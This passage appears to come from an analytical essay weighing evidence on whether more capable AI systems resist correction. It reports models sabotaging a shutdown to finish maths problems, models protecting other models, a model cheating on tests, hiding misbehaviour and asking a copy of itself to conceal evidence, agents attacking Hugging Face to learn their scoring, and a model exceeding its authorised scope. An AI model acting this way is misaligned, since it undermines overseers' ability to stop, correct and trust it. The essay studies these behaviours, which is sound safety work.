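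They also asked about power, and found that models' preference for non-coercive power stayed about the same as the models got larger, while most of the larger ones strongly opposed gaining power by force. If more capable models increasingly valued power as a means to their other ends, their preference for it should have grown. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers train models to give such answers. That may be true, but a defender who discounts the answers about power for this reason should be equally suspicious of the answers about the parrot.

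### Are failures on long tasks consistent or random?

A system that pursues a goal of its own should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore split the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the bridge-building system should order 100 tonnes of steel. If it orders 110 tonnes on every attempt, its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. If it orders 90 tonnes on half its attempts and 110 on the rest, its average order is correct, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but only the first system appears to be pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of average squared error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

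Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, software problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The share of errors that were random grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because longer reasoning often means a harder question, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

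Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error, meaning that they got better at identifying the right target faster than they got better at moving toward it consistently.

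Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This conflicts with a simple version of the competence argument, on which systems should pursue their goals more consistently in longer tasks. It won't surprise someone who expects systems to pursue what people ask, with lapses.

But the measure covers only errors. A builder who completes 99 bridges and botches one at random has entirely random errors, although he is very persistent in building bridges. Soares made his claim about systems that finish long tasks, and such systems have to keep random errors under control. If each step of a 1,000-step task carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal slip, the system will finish only about 37 per cent of the time unless it can catch its slips.

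The paper tests one way to reduce random error, which is to average several answers to the same question. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 20 and the variance is 80, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 2.5, and the random share of the error falls from 80 per cent to 11. According to the paper, a system acting in the world usually can't go back and try again 32 times. Still, companies that want AI to do longer tasks will look for other ways to correct mistakes, so we can't assume that later systems will be as erratic as the models of 2025.

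The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. Only a tiny fraction of possible systems optimise for a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. That is true, but considerable effort can produce rare kinds of system. Only a tiny fraction of possible programs play chess well, for example, and people worked hard and found some.

The study's main limitation for our purposes is that every scored task had a correct answer and nobody cancelled a task halfway. The models therefore had little opportunity to reveal a goal of their own and none to resist an order. Hägele and colleagues add that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

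### A maths quiz and an off switch

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged the shutdown less often.

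In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that the models mostly didn't know which of two instructions mattered more, although the models' behavior at first looks like what the competence argument predicts. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. In the first four versions, the shutdown would stop the model from submitting its answers.

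| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| They say a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| They say that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| They say the same, and add that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown order comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

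The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as compliant only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem. A model that saved its answers first was counted as non-compliant. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

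The models clearly persisted at their assigned task but showed little sign of having a goal of their own. If Gemini had a strong wish to keep existing, being told it was about to be wiped and replaced should have made it comply less often, and it didn't. No other result in the experiment distinguishes between the two hypotheses as well.

It is harder to tell whether the models ever resisted a correction they understood. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had another copy of Gemini assess the model's written reasoning, and checked a sample of its judgments themselves. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. This rose to 89 per cent among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning.

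One commenter thought the warning had been clear enough. If you are taking a maths quiz and have been told to let go of your pen when someone comes for it, you don't hide the pen. A defender of the post compared the situation to an escape room, where if a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, you assume the announcement is part of the game. The escape room comparison is quite persuasive for a quiz with very easy questions and a sudden announcement, but it would be less so for an agent that had been doing real work for a month.

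Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test and agreed that it worked less well than their own. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they say both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation. It isn't very reassuring if a system accepts shutdown only when the instructions are worded the right way.

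Two commenters on the post argued about what would count as worrying. One distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. It is narrow when a model resists being switched off because that would stop the task it has just received, and general when training has left the model with a habit of preserving itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind and a tendency to follow instructions could fully explain the experiment.

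The other commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much, because a system given a new goal in every conversation could still work out each time that staying switched on would help. This matters because a system could then resist correction without what we have called independent wanting. The system that builds bridges or runs ferries on request might protect itself in either job, just because it was doing the job.

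The first commenter answered that if people can set the goal in each conversation, they can also set a rule that outranks it. In our calculation, they would use the instructions to give *w* a high value, and the table shows that this can work. But the second commenter guessed that telling the model something general, such as that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, wouldn't have stopped the sabotage. The first agreed, because the user's intent is unclear when the situation looks to the model like a test. So people would have to foresee a conflict well enough to write a rule for it, which is easy for an off switch and harder for everything else a system might do to finish its work. The second commenter also expected the tendency towards self-protection to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

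Some cases of resistance involve no conflict with an assigned task. A commenter mentioned Anthropic experiments in which models seemed to resist being replaced even when nobody had given them a specific goal. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present in the scenario.

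Ambiguous instructions don't explain this result well, because a model that protects a different model can't easily be protecting its own work. The competence argument doesn't explain it well either, since it gives a system a reason to protect itself for the sake of its goal. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a tendency to protect others, or a general aversion to harming other agents, from human writing. Nobody would have assigned that motive, but it would come from the models' training text rather than from the length of the tasks they can do.

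### Cheating on tests

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating it means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The model also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which it had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions.)

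The cheating counts against the view that systems only want what their latest instructions ask for, since those instructions prohibited it. It fits much better with Christiano's prediction that systems which earn high reward will tend to want reward, or something correlated with it. A desire to score well regardless of instructions would be a stable goal of the system's own. But METR notes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

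METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This sounds like a theory that nothing could count against, but a small calculation shows that it can make sense. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model behaves well, a 40 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10 per cent chance that it misbehaves and hides it. We then watch it and see no misbehaviour. That rules out open misbehaviour, so the remaining chances become

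behaves well: 50/60 ≈ 83%

hides its misbehaviour: 10/60 ≈ 17%

As METR says, a clean record raises the chance of hidden misbehaviour, to 17 per cent. But it raises the chance that the model behaves well by far more in absolute terms, to 83 per cent, so it is still good news overall. METR would be wrong only if it ignored this second increase.

Still, METR has identified a serious obstacle to testing the competence argument. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was taking. As models get better at recognising tests, a model that would resist correction will increasingly behave during tests like one that accepts it. METR says ordinary testing before release can't show whether models are just getting better at evading monitors, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

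### The incidents of 2026

Some of that year's misbehaviour had effects outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scoring them. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in internal tests it hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised.

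Both incidents support the competence argument more than the idea that a more capable assistant is just a more useful one. According to step 3 of the argument, a system will treat a restriction as something to get round, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face treated some restrictions that way. But Christiano's view again fits the incidents at least as well. Agents that care about their scores would try to understand how they are scored, and this explanation doesn't require them to have had any plans for the world beyond the scoring.

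Overstepping a limit is somewhat different from defying an order to stop, but it is a reason to be less confident that a system would obey such an order. A model such as GPT-6.1 Astra can stray outside its scope because it prioritizes finishing the task or because it has misjudged where the scope ends, and each cause would need a different fix.

In the same month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low for its own model Claude Opus 5.5, a recent and highly capable system. This rating would count against the competence argument only if the risk is low because the model accepts correction, rather than because it couldn't do much damage if it resisted. A defender of the argument could accept the rating and choose the second explanation. METR more or less did so for GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that current models' capabilities limit the risk of catastrophe more than their inclinations do.

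We also shouldn't weigh the incidents against the rating by counting them, because agents did far more work in 2026 than in 2023, and we should expect more incidents even if the rate per task had fallen. To learn whether longer tasks bring more resistance, we would need to know how often systems of different ability override a clear order, like the rates of 2 and 70 per cent for systems A and B.

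### Giving the model a goal of its own

One commenter under the Google DeepMind post suggested improving the experiment by giving the model its goal through extra training. In the original experiment, the maths problems came from the user, so another user instruction could override them. The commenter expected that a model trained to pursue the goal might resist shutdown even without conflicting instructions. A defender of the post agreed that resistance would probably be stronger. He said that models already try hard to keep to some trained aims, such as not being racist, when users tell them to do otherwise.

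Researchers could combine this with METR's measurements by taking models with horizons of 40 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours, training each equally strongly towards the same goal, and starting each on a project that serves it. Partway through, the people in charge would order the model to stop, say clearly that the order takes priority, and give no sign that the situation is staged. The models would also need similar training in following instructions, which would be the hardest condition to meet.

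If the competence argument is right, the model with the 12-hour horizon should resist most often. If all three models resist at about the same rate, the resistance comes from the extra training, not from the ability to do long tasks.
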